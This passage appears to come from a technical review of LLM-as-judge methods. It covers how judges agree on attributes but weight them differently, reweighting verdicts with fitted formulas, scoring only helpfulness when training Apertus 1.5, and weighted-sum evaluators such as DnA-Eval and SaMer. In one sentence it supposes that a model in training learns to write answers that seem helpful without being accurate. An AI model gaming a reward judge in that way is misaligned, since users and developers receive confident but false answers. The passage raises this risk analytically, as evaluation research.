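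Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attributes when they chose the same overall winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one comparison of two home-workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 preferred the second. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight rated the first more insightful. The judges apparently identified the same differences but weighted them differently.

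The attributes differ widely, which the average doesn't show. These are some of the agreement rates for judges that chose different winners, where guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.2% |
| Harmfulness | 94.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 92.4% |
| Completeness | 83.8% |
| Instruction adherence | 76.1% |
| Clarity | 71.9% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.4% |
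| Factual accuracy | 64.3% |

So the disagreements come from both stages. Judges that disagree about the winner mostly agree about which answer is longer, but often disagree about which is more accurate. The data can't show whether they chose different winners because they judged the facts differently, or whether each judge's preference for one answer influenced its factuality verdict. The gap between hallucination rate and factual accuracy is also odd, since the two should be close to opposites. At least one of the two questions may not measure what its name suggests.

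The 85.9% also depends on a filter. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges chose different winners, 22% of the possible comparisons passed this filter. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way because the judges gave them in only one order. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading for both attributes and overall winners and counted all pairs, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall winners. The higher agreement on attributes therefore applies only to clear differences.

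To estimate priorities, the researchers predicted each judge's overall verdicts from its attribute verdicts:

P(judge prefers answer A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

d is 1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. The ws are weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights are fitted to individual pairs of answers, so they avoid the main weakness of correlations between model averages.

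The fitted weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed between judges. With a shared set of attribute verdicts, all 19 judges had a positive weight for correctness, but some gave more weight to other qualities, such as following instructions (Gemma 4 31B) or empathy (Gemma 3 27B).

When two judges agreed on every attribute on which they could be compared, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Across the whole collection, pairs of judges chose different winners about 26% of the time. Judges that agreed on the attributes therefore disagreed less often about the winner, and some of their remaining disagreement is probably random variation in the overall verdicts.

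The researchers also replaced parts of the fitted model with those of another judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The original model predicted 82.2% of a judge's verdicts, compared with 79.9% when it used the other judge's weights and 73.9% when it used that judge's attribute verdicts. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements aren't equally large, so the figures don't measure the importance of each stage. Still, the results make it hard to argue that priorities explain most of the disagreement.

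### Changing the priorities

If a judge scores an attribute well but gives it the wrong weight, the user can replace the weights without changing the judge. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each dataset to three quarters of its labels and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where differences in style make the labels easy to predict. Without that dataset, the gain was 4.0 points.

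For four judges, the researchers compared this method with naming the six most important attributes in the prompt and with ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods used the same training labels.

| Judge | Unchanged | Six attributes named in the prompt | Six fitted weights | 87 fitted weights | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
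| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Fitting weights for six attributes gave most of the benefit of fitting them for 87, which takes 174 requests per pair when each attribute is judged in both orders. On the strongest of the four judges, naming the attributes in the prompt worked as well as fitting weights. Fine-tuning worked better than fitted weights on three judges with all the labels, but worse on all four with only 256 labels per dataset.

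A developer can therefore change the priorities behind a verdict without changing the judge, by applying different weights in a formula outside it. The quality of those weights depends on the labels used to fit them. If the labels favor longer answers, the new verdicts will too, and datasets differ widely in this respect. Choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K.

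### Helpfulness in place of four criteria

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested whether a judge could score helpfulness alone instead of four criteria. In one stage of training, a large judge, Qwen3-235B, had scored answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the final score was the average of the four. In a later stage, the model being trained wrote 8 or 12 answers to each prompt, and a judge had to score them all while the training ran. Scoring only helpfulness takes a quarter of the requests.

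They began with the correlations between the four scores on answers to 60,829 prompts, written by a pool of 30 models. Easy prompts and strong models raise all four scores at once, so the researchers removed both effects:

adjusted score = score − average for the prompt − average for the model + overall average

Suppose a model that averages 3.5 scores 4.0 on a prompt where answers average 4.5, and the overall average is 3.8. The expected score is 4.5 + 3.5 − 3.8 = 4.2, so the adjusted score is −0.2, meaning the answer is slightly worse than expected. The adjusted scores correlated as follows.

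| | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | .710 | .748 | .644 |
| Honesty | | .680 | .745 |
| Instruction following | | | .641 |

Before the adjustment, the correlations ranged from .749 to .849. These figures don't by themselves establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that using one criterion is a safe simplification. After the adjustment, helpfulness and truthfulness have a correlation of .644, so they share only about 41% of their remaining variation. Some of this overlap comes from the rubrics, under which an error lowers the scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

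The researchers then checked how often each score ranked the correct or preferred answer first on three benchmarks. The table also shows results for RM-Bench's easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, and hard pairs, where it favours the wrong one.

| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | **77.5%** | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
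| RewardBench 2 | **76.1%** | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| RM-Bench | 79.3% | 80.8% | 80.3% | **81.6%** |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | **88.5%** | 85.5% | 87.8% | 82.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 67.9% | 74.6% | 71.5% | **80.4%** |

Truthfulness had the best average over the three benchmarks, about 0.2 points above helpfulness, the runner-up. The researchers still chose helpfulness, because truthfulness correlated least with the other criteria and so represented them least well. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the average of all four scores, but weaker if the aim is to reward good answers, because a criterion that differs from the rest may measure something they miss.

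The results on the hard pairs suggest that this happened. From the easy pairs to the hard ones, accuracy fell by 20.6 points for helpfulness and 1.8 points for truthfulness. On at least 12.5% of the hard pairs, the judge put the correct answer first when scoring truthfulness but not when scoring helpfulness. Lack of knowledge can't explain those cases, because the same model judged the same answers. The helpfulness rubric also puts accuracy first, so style appears to have influenced the judge more than the rubric did. The problem barely shows in the overall RM-Bench figures, 79.3% and 81.6%, because style raises accuracy for helpfulness on the easy pairs and lowers it on the hard ones.

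In the later stage, Apertus 1.5 used a newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B. With the helpfulness rubric, this judge matched or beat the older one on all three benchmarks and improved most on the hard pairs, so the fault is probably smaller in the training itself. That training raised the models' average scores on a broad set of tests, but only training a second model on all four scores could show whether the shortcut did any harm.

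A rough calculation suggests that such a shortcut is safer when helpfulness and truthfulness are more strongly correlated. In each round, the training took the answers with the highest and lowest helpfulness scores and taught the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. If the scores follow a bell curve and helpfulness correlates with truthfulness at .644, the preferred answer would be the less truthful one in about 4% of pairs chosen from 12 answers. With a correlation of .3, this would rise to about 24%. The correlation could well be lower in training than in the test, because one model's answers to the same prompt differ less than answers from 30 models. It may also fall as training continues if the model learns to write answers that seem helpful without being accurate.

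The shortcut is reasonable for choosing between answers when the criteria usually favour the same one. It is risky when an answer can be impressively written but false, and it can't measure truthfulness separately. A developer can test for the problem by scoring a sample of answer pairs on all the criteria and looking only at the pairs where the criteria favour different answers.

### Scoring criteria first and combining them

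Another approach calculates the overall verdict from the separate scores, so the weights are visible. In *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the judge works in four steps.

1. If the user has not supplied criteria, the judge proposes three after reading only the question.
2. It scores both answers on each criterion, with a separate request for every criterion.
3. It gives each criterion a percentage weight, again from the question alone.
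4. A program multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and compares the totals.

The researchers compared this method with asking for overall scores directly, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on four sets of human preferences. With ties included, it agreed with people more than direct scoring did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and preference set, equally in two and less in one. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

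| Test set | Overall scores | Reasoning, then overall scores | Criteria, then weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 70.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| InstruSum | 38.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| MT-Bench, 400 pairs | 67.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% |
| FairEval | 46.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 39.6%. That figure is a relative gain, from 42.4% to 59.1% agreement for GPT-4 on FairEval with ties excluded. With ties included, agreement rose by 5 percentage points.

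Agreement fell in 14 of the 16 combinations when the judge did the arithmetic on the criterion scores itself instead of leaving it to a program. It is less clear that splitting the verdict into criteria helped, because the method also makes more requests, and Lail and Markham found that averaging repeated scores helps by itself. A fair comparison would ask the overall question as many times as the method asks about criteria. Another limitation is that all four judges date from 2023.

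In *SaMer*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to set the weights for each request. For each question, the model selects which of 42 criteria apply, scores the answer on them and predicts how much each should count. A question about errors in code might need mostly correctness, while a request for a poem might need originality. The training data contain 135,402 pairs of answers in 36 kinds of situation, with GPT-4o's verdict on each relevant criterion. Feng and colleagues report that the model outperformed existing evaluators on a range of tests. Its weights are visible but not neutral, because the model learned them from overall preferences and may have picked up the same stylistic bias.

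Weighted sums usually do somewhat better than one overall question, but they cost more. They also let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and better weights can't fix this. Suppose helpfulness counts for 70% and harmlessness for 30%. An excellent explanation of winter that tells a child to look straight at the Sun might score 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, for a total of 3.8. A plainer, safe explanation with scores of 3 and 5 gets only 3.6. A user who would never accept the dangerous answer should first reject every answer below a minimum harmlessness score, then apply the weights to the rest. Safe RLHF sets a similar limit, but on average harmfulness over many answers, so a single harmful answer can still get through.
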